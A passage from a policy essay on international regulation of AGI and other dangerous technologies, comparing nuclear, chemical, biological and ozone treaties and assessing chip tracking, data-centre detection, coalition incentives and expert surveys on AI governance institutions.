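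AGI is harder to dismiss as speculation now than when they wrote, and none of these measures would stop a company from losing control of a powerful system. But they would help against tyranny, because journalists and watchdogs who already know how to investigate a welfare agency's software would be better prepared to investigate a global inspectorate's.

### Safeguards when many members are not democracies

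Technoprogressives would reply that a body can be powerful and still answer to the people it affects. The usual means are elections, courts, limited mandates, open records, rival institutions and leaders whom members can remove. Within a democracy, these support one another. But a global regulator would also need to include China and many other states without free elections, because dangerous work can take place there too.

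Elections are the hardest check on power to transfer to a global authority. If a world assembly allocated seats by population, China would hold about one in six, and the Communist Party would decide who filled them. Giving each government one vote, as the UN General Assembly does, would give the citizens of a dictatorship no more influence. The assembly could seat only delegates who had won free elections, but the excluded governments would then have little reason to let inspectors in. An advisory panel of citizens chosen by lottery might work better, although members from police states could be punished at home for speaking honestly.

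Courts are more promising, because an independent court in one place can help people elsewhere. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down an order freezing the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a UN Security Council sanctions list, because he had no fair chance to contest the evidence against him. The following year, the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such cases. Judges in democracies had helped make a body with undemocratic members somewhat fairer. But a scientist in a country without independent courts would still depend on the regulator's own judges.

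A global authority could have a limited mandate without having democratic members, because authoritarian governments also guard their sovereignty and would insist on strict limits to what inspectors could demand from a state. But they would have much less reason to limit what a state could do to its own citizens. A dictator who would never let foreign inspectors into a barracks might welcome a treaty that required him to monitor everyone in the country, particularly if other governments supplied the equipment. In Bostrom's scheme, national governments would carry out the surveillance. Many national tyrannies, with equipment and an excuse provided by a treaty, may therefore be a greater danger than a single world government.

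The charter could guard against this by allowing the regulator to monitor listed materials, machines and facilities but forbidding it to require, fund or use general surveillance of the population. That would keep it close to Hughes's plan but leave the world exposed to Bostrom's worst case, in which a technology lets anyone cause mass destruction with ordinary materials. Technoprogressives who want both freedom and complete protection would have to show that no such technology is possible.

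Open records can work across borders because newspapers in free countries can report what newspapers in dictatorships cannot. Rival institutions work only if different people control them. If the same majority of governments appoints the inspectors, the judges and the director, whoever wins over that majority controls all three. Bostrom suggests a technical way to divide control, "structured transparency", in which a surveillance system can operate only with permission from several independent parties. He leaves open how likely this is to be achieved in practice.

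The power to remove a regulator's leaders can protect the regulator or weaken it. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to dismiss José Bustani, the head of the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. American officials accused him of mismanagement, while he said they objected to his efforts to bring Iraq under the body's inspections. A tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful the next year, but his successor was already in office. Requiring published reasons and a judge's approval before a dismissal took effect would make a similar removal harder.

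An expiry date may be the most useful safeguard for a global regulator with a mixed membership, because a captured regulator would close unless enough members voted to keep it. Suppose the regulator has 99 members and major decisions need 66 votes. Without an expiry date, a bloc of 34 governments can block abolition and keep a tyrannical regulator open, but with one, the same bloc can block renewal and close a good regulator. The better rule depends on whether members fear the regulator more than the technology.

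### When the cure is as dangerous as the disease

In an example with invented figures, the world has a 0.5% chance of an existential catastrophe each year, and a global regulator would cut it to 0.2%. Over a century, this would lower the chance of a catastrophe from about 39% to 18%. But if the regulator also adds a 0.3% chance each year of a permanent tyranny, and this counts as equally bad, the combined risk is about 0.5% a year again, so the regulator brings no net reduction in risk.

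The break-even point depends on how bad the tyranny would be. If it is half as bad as the catastrophe, the regulator is worthwhile as long as it adds less than a 0.6% annual risk of tyranny. If it is twice as bad, because people would suffer under it forever, the limit is 0.15%. Only the added risk counts, since a world without the regulator could also become a tyranny. Bostrom notes that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny, if it prevented governments from building a worse one in a panic.

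The balance also depends on how long the danger and the regulator last. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability can close, for example when someone invents a good defence. Suppose the danger lasts 30 years but the regulator lasts 100. The regulator reduces the total risk of catastrophe by about 9 percentage points (30 × 0.3), then keeps adding a risk of tyranny for another 70 years. To break even over the century, it could add only about 0.09% a year. If the regulator were shut down after 30 years, it could add 0.3% a year.

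A weaker regulator can also be the better choice. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.5% without a regulator. Laboratory inspections might cut that only to 0.4% but add a 0.02% risk of tyranny, for a total of 0.42%. Watching everyone might cut the risk of catastrophe to 0.1% but add a 0.4% risk of tyranny, for a total of 0.5%. Universal surveillance would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by four times as much as inspections, but leave people no safer than they would be without a regulator.

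Nobody knows the true probabilities, and even fifty years without a tyranny would be weak evidence that a global regulator was safe. Cremer and Kemp warn that calculations with such uncertain numbers can make personal guesses look scientific. The regulator's members would learn more from earlier signs, such as whether it obeyed its judges, published its records and gave back emergency powers on time.

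## What past treaties show about inspection and enforcement

Governments have already given international bodies some of the powers that Hughes wanted for his regulator, and most of the evidence on how well such powers work comes from four treaties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants for signs of weapons work, mostly under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, which covers chemicals that damage the ozone layer, have no inspectors. The Soviet Union broke the biological treaty on an enormous scale, while the Montreal Protocol has nearly eliminated the chemicals it covers, so inspectors alone can't explain why some treaties work and others fail.

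| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring covers | Uranium, plutonium and the plants that handle them | Declared weapons, former weapons factories, and plants that use listed chemicals | Nothing independently; governments are supposed to file yearly declarations | Production and trade, as governments report them |
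| Inspectors' powers | Routine visits, cameras, seals and samples; wider access in some states | Routine visits, plus challenge inspections at any site | None | None |
| Resources | About €172 million a year | About 500 staff and roughly €80 million a year | A support unit of about four people | A small secretariat, and a fund that has given developing countries more than $4 billion |
| Penalties | Referral to the UN Security Council | Loss of voting rights; referral to the Security Council | Complaint to the Security Council | Loss of treaty privileges; no trade in the chemicals with non-members |
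| Measured results | Nine nuclear-armed states today | Destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of declared weapons | Nobody can measure compliance | About 98% of the chemicals phased out |
| Main failure | Secret work in Iraq and North Korea; lost track of Iran's uranium | Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining | The secret Soviet programme | Illegal production in China after 2012 |

### Nuclear inspectors and the loss of Iran's uranium

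IAEA inspectors work much like auditors. A government declares how much nuclear material it holds and where. The inspectors weigh and sample the material, compare it with the plant's records, and leave cameras and seals to monitor it until they return. In 2024 they carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 locations in 190 states, according to the IAEA. The agency's 2026 safeguards budget is roughly two-fifths of its regular budget and works out at about €130,000 for each of those locations. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* shows that governments have frozen the regular budget in cash terms.

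An audit of declared material misses anything a government leaves out. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme partly on a site that inspectors regularly visited. The IAEA responded with the additional protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit undeclared places and look for traces of nuclear work. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), by June 2026 the agency had concluded for only 75 states that all nuclear material was in peaceful use and none was hidden. It was still evaluating 63 others that had accepted the protocol. For most states, the IAEA can at best confirm what governments have declared.

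Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and today there are nine. Alliances and the cost of a bomb explain some of that restraint, so inspection doesn't account for all of it. Inspectors also can't stop a government they have caught cheating. In 1992 their samples showed that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted, but it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

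Iran is the most important recent case. The IAEA told its governing board that in 2019 and 2020 inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three places Iran had not declared, even though Iran had tried to clean them. Nuclear work leaves traces that are very hard to remove, but inspectors have to get into a site to find them.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) were due at a newly declared enrichment plant in Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day Israel, later joined by the United States, began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA (2026) had also been unable to verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium since the attacks. If all of it was enriched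 to 60%, the highest level Iran had reached, it contains 264 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that makes a bomb explode. The agency counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as enough for one weapon, so this would be enough for about ten. The IAEA (2025) repeated in a letter to Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of one weapon's worth within a month.

In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out, according to Murphy (2026), *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Iran's ambassador answered that this blamed the victim and reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. The bombing did end the inspections, but Iran has since chosen what to reopen,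 and in the latest quarter inspectors saw only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Satellite images are a poor substitute for inspections. The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all enrichment* described images of regular traffic at a tunnel entrance in Isfahan and activity at two enrichment sites, but the agency could not confirm the purpose from the images alone.

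Iran has therefore faced both of the penalties that Hughes proposed, sanctions and military force. Earlier Security Council resolutions against Iran came back into effect in 2025, as the U.S. government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) noted, and a year later the inspectors were still waiting. Sanctions had achieved more a decade before. A penalty gives a government a reason to comply only if compliance brings relief, and in 2015 Iran accepted tight limits and unusually close inspection in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019.

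The attacks left the inspectors knowing less about the uranium than they had before, and uranium is portable. Supporters of the bombing could argue that destroying an enrichment plant is worth more than monitoring it, which may be true for the plant itself.

### Chemical weapons inspectors and a biological treaty without any

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a whole class of weapons, while industry still uses many of the same ingredients. Hughes hardly considered it in 2007, and concluded that monitoring agencies like the IAEA were the only progress on such technologies, "and that slight". He also credited Richard Nixon with dismantling America's chemical weapons, but it was the biological weapons that Nixon gave up. The United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapons in July 2023 under OPCW inspection, which completed the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared.

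The destruction of declared stockpiles under the Chemical Weapons Convention is one of the clearest results in arms control, because inspectors can weigh the weapons and watch them being destroyed. But this doesn't show whether a government kept other weapons back. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had carried out further attacks with sarin and chlorine. Chlorine is especially difficult for inspectors because every country needs it to treat water, so finding a tank of it isn't evidence of a weapons program.

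The investigators could still establish what had happened from samples, munitions and witnesses, but punishment was harder. In 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW that had been naming those responsible. The members of the convention then gave the OPCW its own power to assign blame, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, but neither step hurt the Syrian government much.

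The convention also allows something close to the "anytime, anywhere" inspections that Hughes thought the great powers would refuse. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the accused government may not refuse. Only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop it. No government made such a demand in the convention's first quarter-century. Accusing another state may reveal how the accuser's spies work, invite an accusation in return, and clear a guilty government if the inspectors find nothing. A new regulator could avoid some of these problems by choosing a few sites at random each year, so that an inspection would not imply an accusation.

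In 2001 the Bush administration rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the negotiations collapsed. American officials argued that inspectors would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. The United States remained a member of the convention, although Hughes wrote twice that the administration had withdrawn from it. The error matters to his case because it makes governments look unwilling to accept a ban, when they had accepted the ban but refused to let anyone check compliance.

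The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and outside scientists could not establish the cause until the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed. A suspicious government could have complained to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. In 2022 Russia used this procedure to accuse the United States of military biological work at laboratories in Ukraine, and the council voted down its request for an investigation. An inspectorate might not have persuaded the council either, but it could have cleared an innocent laboratory, which no one can currently do to a sceptic's satisfaction.

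### How the Montreal Protocol worked without inspectors

Members of the Montreal Protocol report their own production of ozone-depleting chemicals, and no international inspector enters their factories. They still phased out nearly all of that production. Few companies made the chemicals, and those companies were developing substitutes. Members agreed not to trade the chemicals with non-members, which gave other countries a reason to join. Richer members paid poorer ones to convert their factories.

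The chemicals also stay in the air for decades, so anyone with good instruments can check the reports. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although reported production had fallen almost to zero by 2010. Measurements at stations in South Korea and Japan showed that roughly half of the increase came from eastern China. The Chinese government closed illegal plants, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back.

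Discovery took about six years. That delay was tolerable for the ozone layer, which will recover slightly later as a result, but detection that slow would be useless against an engineered virus. The outcome also depended on a government willing to act on foreign evidence about its own firms, and a government running a secret weapons programme would be unlikely to do the same.

### What 224 studies found about penalties

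Four treaties are too few to show whether penalties work in general. Steven Hoffman, a professor of global health law at York University in Toronto, and colleagues took up this question in a 2022 review, which Hoffman described in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Over ten years the team searched 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. Only 82 of them reported enough detail for the team to combine their results statistically, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with Hoffman's co-author Mathieu Poirier.

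The studies measured different things, such as trade, child labour and human rights, so the reviewers converted the estimates to a common scale. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security did not, on average. The reviewers then asked whether any feature of these less successful treaties was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman explain in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules did not help measurably. Only enforcement mechanisms did, meaning provisions that let a court, committee or other authority impose a specific consequence.

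This is the best statistical support available for Hughes's insistence on penalties. A treaty that only asks governments to report, or lets a committee express concern, probably won't change much. Poirier and Hoffman also found that the Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour and worse human-rights practices. They suggest repressive governments may have joined for the diplomatic credit, knowing they would face few consequences. A technology treaty without penalties could attract members for the same reason.

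The evidence does not support everything on Hughes's list. Poirier and Hoffman mention financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies, and the plan for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, even counted "naming and shaming" as enforcement, but none of this is evidence for military force. The copyright treaties, Hughes's model of an enforceable agreement, fall under trade, where treaties worked with or without an enforcement mechanism. The result on oversight is not a reason to do without inspectors, because a committee cannot punish a breach it doesn't know about.

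It is also unclear whether the penalties caused the better results. Studies found the largest effects when a treaty was signed, much smaller ones at ratification, and none when it came into force. Penalties normally apply only once a treaty is in force, so if fear of them had caused the better results, the effects should have appeared then. Governments may prepare early, or those that accept penalties may already intend to comply, a version of what *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005) calls the "very real problem of selection bias". Simmons and Hopkins argued that a treaty can both attract willing governments and hold them to their promises afterwards.

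The method is also poor at detecting whether a treaty has made a rare catastrophe less likely. Suppose a treaty halved the yearly risk of nuclear war from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of fifty years without a war would rise from 61% to 78%. A researcher who saw fifty peaceful years could hardly tell whether the treaty had lowered the risk, even if it was among the most valuable ever signed.

### What makes cheating easy to detect

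The four regimes suggest that inspection is more likely to succeed if the forbidden work needs a large facility, an input that is hard to obtain, or equipment from a few suppliers, and if it leaves traces that outlast a clean-up. It also helps if legitimate work looks different from forbidden work, which is not the case with chlorine.

The chance of detecting a secret project also depends on how long it takes. Suppose inspectors, spies and informers together have a 30% chance each year of discovering one. They would have an 83% chance of finding a five-year project before it finishes, but only a 16% chance of finding a six-month project in time. Projects that need large facilities or scarce inputs are therefore easier to catch, both because they are more noticeable and because they take longer to complete.

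| | Facility | Scarce inputs and suppliers | Lasting traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Usually large | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Particles that survive cleaning |
| Training the largest AI models | Very large | Advanced chips from a few companies | Few, unless the hardware keeps records |
| Running or adapting a copied model | Can be small | Far fewer chips | Almost none |
| Making dangerous DNA | A laboratory bench | Many suppliers; some specialised chemicals | Order records; otherwise little before a release |
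| Self-replicating nanomachines | Unknown | Unknown | Perhaps heat, after a release |

### Counting chips and finding data centres

Training the largest AI models meets most of these conditions. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of those chips, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore record every new AI chip and follow it to a data centre, whereas nuclear inspectors have no bottleneck this narrow.

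Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into three parts: tracking new chips, checking what known chips are doing, and finding hidden chips. They consider the first two at least technically achievable. Public information helps with the third more than one might expect. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's approximately 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Many of the rest probably have ordinary owners too, but on the order of a million might remain unaccounted for.

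Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, but satellite images can help locate large data centres. A data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. In one test, a satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and none below. The cooling units for 1,000 chips resemble those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten add that nobody can fully rule out even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner is actively hiding it.

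Whether this is good enough depends on what the treaty forbids. The draft agreements to halt AI set very different ceilings on the computing used to train a model. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ operations, while *A Narrow Path* allows up to 10²⁷. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum, a hidden cluster would reach the ceilings in roughly these times:

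| Hidden chips | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

Satellites alone could do much to enforce the looser ceiling, because breaking it within a year would take close to 100,000 chips. They would be nearly useless for the stricter one, which someone could break in a month with 1,000 chips in a building that looks like a supermarket. Scher and colleagues account for this by having their treaty monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s, which relies on tracing chips to their owners and could not be done with satellites alone. A stricter limit gives more protection if everyone obeys it, but is harder for inspectors to verify.

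Better training methods and newer chips gradually turn the first situation into the second. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability a hundredfold in four years, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would then take 10²⁵, and a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could train it in a month instead of eight years. Newer chips also fit more computing into the same building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail first, while factory records and monitoring inside known data centres would keep working longer. Chip tracking is therefore worth starting early, because inspectors can never fully reconstruct where years of unrecorded chips went.

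The simplest checks inside a known data centre have precedents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates counting chips by their unique identifiers as highly feasible within a year, and joint monitoring of everything that passes through the entrances as feasible within two. The entrance monitoring comes from START, the American–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, under which American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia. START's methods were, as Hughes wrote, "far less certain" than inspection at any time and place, but the two countries accepted them for years despite distrusting each other.

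Counting chips does not reveal what they compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways to find out. One uses security features inside the chips to log their work. Two add outside devices that would copy the data passing between chips or measure their power use, so that inspectors could compare the results with what the company declared. The other three, which could start almost at once, rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The hardware methods still need research, and Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around them until engineers have built and tested much better versions.

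They also warn that monitoring could expose trade secrets and concentrate power. If a device can both observe a chip and switch it off, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

Baker and colleagues would let other members presume that a state which refuses inspection is breaking the rules, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Iran shows that this presumption can be hard to apply, because a government that keeps inspectors out after an attack may be hiding something, may fear that their findings will help someone choose the next targets, or both. A break in access would also be harder to make up for in AI. Inspectors who return to a nuclear site can still weigh whatever uranium is there, but by the time they return to a data centre and count the chips, a model trained in their absence may already be on computers elsewhere.

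Chip inspections can help prevent the next dangerous model, but they can do very little about one that is already public. This is the largest gap in any system based on hardware. Running a published model takes a tiny fraction of the chips that trained it. Baker and colleagues deliberately limit their methods to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and adapting a downloaded model can take much less. Scher and colleagues set a lower ceiling of 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model, which 100 H100s could reach in a month.

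Because a few countries control the supply of chips, that supply could be used to punish violations as well as detect them. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say what should happen after a violation is detected. One obvious response is to stop selling chips, parts and repairs to the offender, much as the Montreal Protocol's members refused to trade with non-members. The supplier countries could do this without a Security Council vote. The cutoff would most hurt countries that depend on imports, but it would take effect slowly because their existing chips would keep working for years. It would be much less effective against a country that could make its own advanced chips, or against an offender that was itself a supplier.

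### Gene synthesis and nanotechnology

No company dominates gene synthesis the way TSMC dominates advanced chipmaking. Many companies sell DNA, laboratories can make it on a benchtop, and permitted work closely resembles forbidden work. The rules are also uneven. The American policy of November 2026 binds only recipients of federal life-sciences funding, Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. None of these requires a government that inspects its own laboratories to show the results to another government.

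DNA suppliers that sell to the public are easy to test. An inspector can pose as a customer and order a harmless sequence that ought to trigger a check. If a supplier lets through one such order in ten, 30 test orders have a 96% chance of exposing at least one lapse. Testing costs little and requires no right to enter the premises, and a government can penalize a supplier simply by removing it from the approved list. As with the Montreal Protocol's air samples, inspectors can gather the evidence without the offender's permission. This method would not work on a state laboratory that makes DNA for itself, or on the benchtop machines that Hughes wanted an international register to track.

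Inspectors might track the specialised chemicals that most DNA synthesisers consume, though newer enzyme-based machines use different ones. Large state biological weapons programmes would still need staff, animals and containment laboratories, which spies could detect and whistleblowers could report.

Self-replicating nanomachines are the hardest case to assess because nobody has built one. An inspectorate founded now would not know what equipment to register or what a suspicious factory would look like. Hughes passed on a useful idea from nanotechnology researchers, who suggested designing replicators that need specific materials to reproduce. If the chosen material were rare in nature and came from a few suppliers, this would create an artificial bottleneck like the one enriched uranium provides for nuclear weapons. He also favoured factories run by sealed software that prevents them from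 making dangerous devices. Both measures would make accidents less likely and honest builders easier to inspect. But someone who wanted a weapon would leave them out, and the satellites watching for heat could then detect the machines only after they had escaped.

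## How states could be brought to create new institutions

Most of the promising ways to inspect AI development work only if governments let the inspectors in, and no government has yet agreed to that. Technoprogressives and their allies have suggested three ways to change this. Governments could negotiate through the United Nations, where every country has a seat. A smaller group could start alone and make membership attractive enough for others to join. Or an international social movement could force governments to act. By December 2026 the first two routes had produced a scientific panel, an annual conference and several rival groups, but no global body able to inspect an AI laboratory.

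### Why governments join, stay out or cheat

A government outside an AI agreement can benefit from the safety that other countries' restraint provides while it keeps developing AI. Thierer concluded that no major power will restrain itself while its rivals advance. One remedy is a treaty that binds nobody until all the important countries have ratified it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has such a clause, which names 44 countries that must ratify. This gave each of the 44 a veto, and thirty years later the treaty is still not in force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

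A coalition can instead make countries worse off if they stay out. Suppose a country values the freedom to race at 10 and would lose 16 if it were cut off from all imported AI chips. If its loss is proportional to the share of world supply the coalition controls, the country is better off joining once that share exceeds 10/16, or about 63%. Twenty countries with 70% of the supply could therefore bring in a holdout that a hundred countries with 30% could not.

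Members also have to expect punishment if they cheat. If a secret violation is worth 10 to a member and the penalty is 30, cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of getting caught is above one in three. If the member thinks there is only an even chance that the others would impose the penalty, the chance of getting caught has to be above two in three to deter it. Penalties don't deter a member that expects to build something so powerful that nobody could punish it afterwards.

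Poorer countries have a different reason to join: help with skills, equipment and institutions, known as capacity-building. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN's first conference on AI governance drew more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Rich countries could offer access to computing power in return for inspection rights, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers help with peaceful technology. Few poor countries could train a dangerous model, but their membership matters because a company could move its data centres to any country that had stayed out.

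### Hughes's movement and Wood's sequence

Hughes did not expect governments to make this bargain on their own. In his 2007 chapter, he recalled that Albert Einstein had called for a supranational authority in 1947, and said creating one would be as difficult as it had been since then. It would take "a global movement powerful enough to force reluctant corporations and nation-states" to put survival first. The movement would have to continue after the regulator began work, because officials need public pressure to resist capture by the industries they oversee.

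He admitted that this might sound quixotic, but pointed out that political forecasts often fail. The Soviet Union collapsed when most people expected the Cold War to continue, and a worldwide protest movement rose against global financial institutions when capitalism seemed unchallenged. These surprises show that politics can change suddenly, though neither produced an international regulator.

States have created new institutions without pressure from a movement. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in 1953, and governments founded it four years later, largely because the superpowers saw advantages in it. Movements have also succeeded. In the 1990s, campaigners against landmines worked with Canada and other willing governments on a treaty outside the UN's stalled negotiations, and more than 160 countries eventually joined. The United States, Russia and China did not,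 and several members near Russia began to leave in 2025.

A landmine treaty protects people in the countries that keep it, even if the great powers stay out. An AI treaty would not work as well without them. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to UN figures that Tanner and colleagues report.

Public pressure may sometimes have changed a superpower's policy. Around a million people gathered in New York in June 1982 to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, and in 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other. Historians disagree about how much the protesters contributed. Soviet citizens could not freely hold such a protest against their own government's weapons, and Chinese citizens could not today. Hughes observed that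 people under authoritarian governments cannot organise. A movement can therefore put much more pressure on Washington than on Beijing, which lets opponents argue that the movement helps China.

Wood agrees that institutions need a movement behind them. In September 2026 he set out a sequence on dw2 in which technology depends on governance, governance on strong institutions, institutions on organised power, organised power on a narrative, and the narrative on ethical limits. He imagines the organised power as a multinational coalition connected by AI, and warns that many earlier movements broke up or lost momentum.

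Wood says that ethics and institutions influence each other, and that practical work need not wait for everyone to agree on ethics. Waiting for that agreement would make reform hopelessly slow. A modest institution can therefore come first. For example, an office that published reliable figures on AI accidents would give campaigners something to organise around.

Wood does not say how the coalition would gain leverage over any particular government. Technoprogressives drew 140 people to their London conference that month, so they would have to work through much larger organisations, such as the trade unions and faith groups that signed the March 2026 declaration on AI. Those groups have their own narratives and would probably not adopt Wood's.

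### What Glenn's surveys can and cannot show

Jerome Glenn's Millennium Project, an international network of futurists, has asked several hundred people what an institution for governing AGI should look like. In the first phase, Glenn's team asked 55 experts from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Russia 22 questions. Wood helped write the questions and conducted some of the interviews, as he explained on dw2.

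The team collected the 55 experts' views less systematically than readers might assume. According to The Millennium Project (2023), it interviewed about 25 of the experts and took the views of the other 30 from existing sources. Sam Altman's, for example, came from YouTube and OpenAI's blog. Heinonen and Pättikangas (2023), in *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence*, add that the experts chose which questions to answer. Readers can therefore use the collection to find out which issues experts raise, but not to count how many hold each view.

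The second phase was a real-time Delphi, an online survey in which participants can return, read one another's comments and revise their answers. It ran for about six weeks at the end of 2023. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports that 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 answered at least one question. *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, on the project's website, reports that 335 people assessed the proposals, although about a third of those who signed in answered no questions.

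Most participants wanted both national and global controls. Under the Millennium Project's recommended scheme, a developer would have to prove in an audit that its AGI was safe before a national government could license it. Authorised outsiders would make unannounced inspections, and a UN agency would certify each country's licensing procedure. The agency and governments could intercept chip deliveries to serious repeat offenders and restrict their electricity. But the questions about licensing covered only nonmilitary AGI, so the scheme would leave out the armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

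Participants also rated how effective five kinds of institution would be.

| Model | Rated high or very high | Rated low or very low | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies, academics and campaigners, assisted by narrow AI systems | 50% | 20% | 179 |
| A UN AGI agency that leaves some functions to existing international bodies | 46% | 24% | 184 |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 25% | 187 |
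| The most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres, open to all treaty members | 42% | 36% | 180 |
| A UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 26% | 190 |

The first two figures are a point lower than those the Millennium Project published, because it added rounded percentages. The order of the figures means little, because even in a random sample of this size each would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and these participants were volunteers whom the network had recruited. Nearly as many of them had faith in AGI that nobody owns as in a UN agency to control it. Some doubted that the UN could enforce anything, since it had not stopped the spread of nuclear weapons or the use of landmines.

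The Millennium Project also recommends the design feature that its survey participants rated lowest. Of seven features for a UN agency, continuous auditing by software inside every AGI came last, with 29% of participants scoring it nine or ten out of ten. The highest-rated, with 70%, was a way to switch off an AGI that broke its rules. The surveys are a useful catalogue of designs and objections, but they offer little evidence about which design would work and none about which one governments would accept.

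### An inspectorate, a scientific panel or a shared laboratory

Proposals for an international AI agency often combine jobs that require different things from governments. An inspectorate, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, checks whether countries are keeping an agreement. It needs rules to check against, a right of entry, and a body to receive its findings. A scientific panel, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, reviews published research and tells governments what experts know. It can report that a danger is growing but cannot find out what a particular company is doing. In a joint research laboratory, such as the European physics centre CERN, countries fund work together and share the results.

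A joint laboratory would end a race only if its members closed their own projects. If five countries with leading AI projects founded a joint one but kept their own, they would add a sixth competitor. CERN's members never had to close their own projects, because particle physics offered no comparable military or commercial advantage.

The supervised computing centres in Glenn's survey would give every member the same right to use their chips for research, and supervisors could see what each member was doing with them. The Millennium Project credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Participants objected that companies would lose their profits, that the centres would be an irresistible target for hackers, and that countries outside the treaty could build an AGI anyway. These objections may explain why the proposal received the most low ratings of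 the five in the survey.

Governments give up the least when they create a scientific panel, which needs only some money and experts' time, and the most when they create an inspectorate. This may explain why the UN created a panel first. Keeping the two bodies separate also helps, because a company is more likely to explain its research frankly to scientists who cannot penalise it.

### The route through the United Nations

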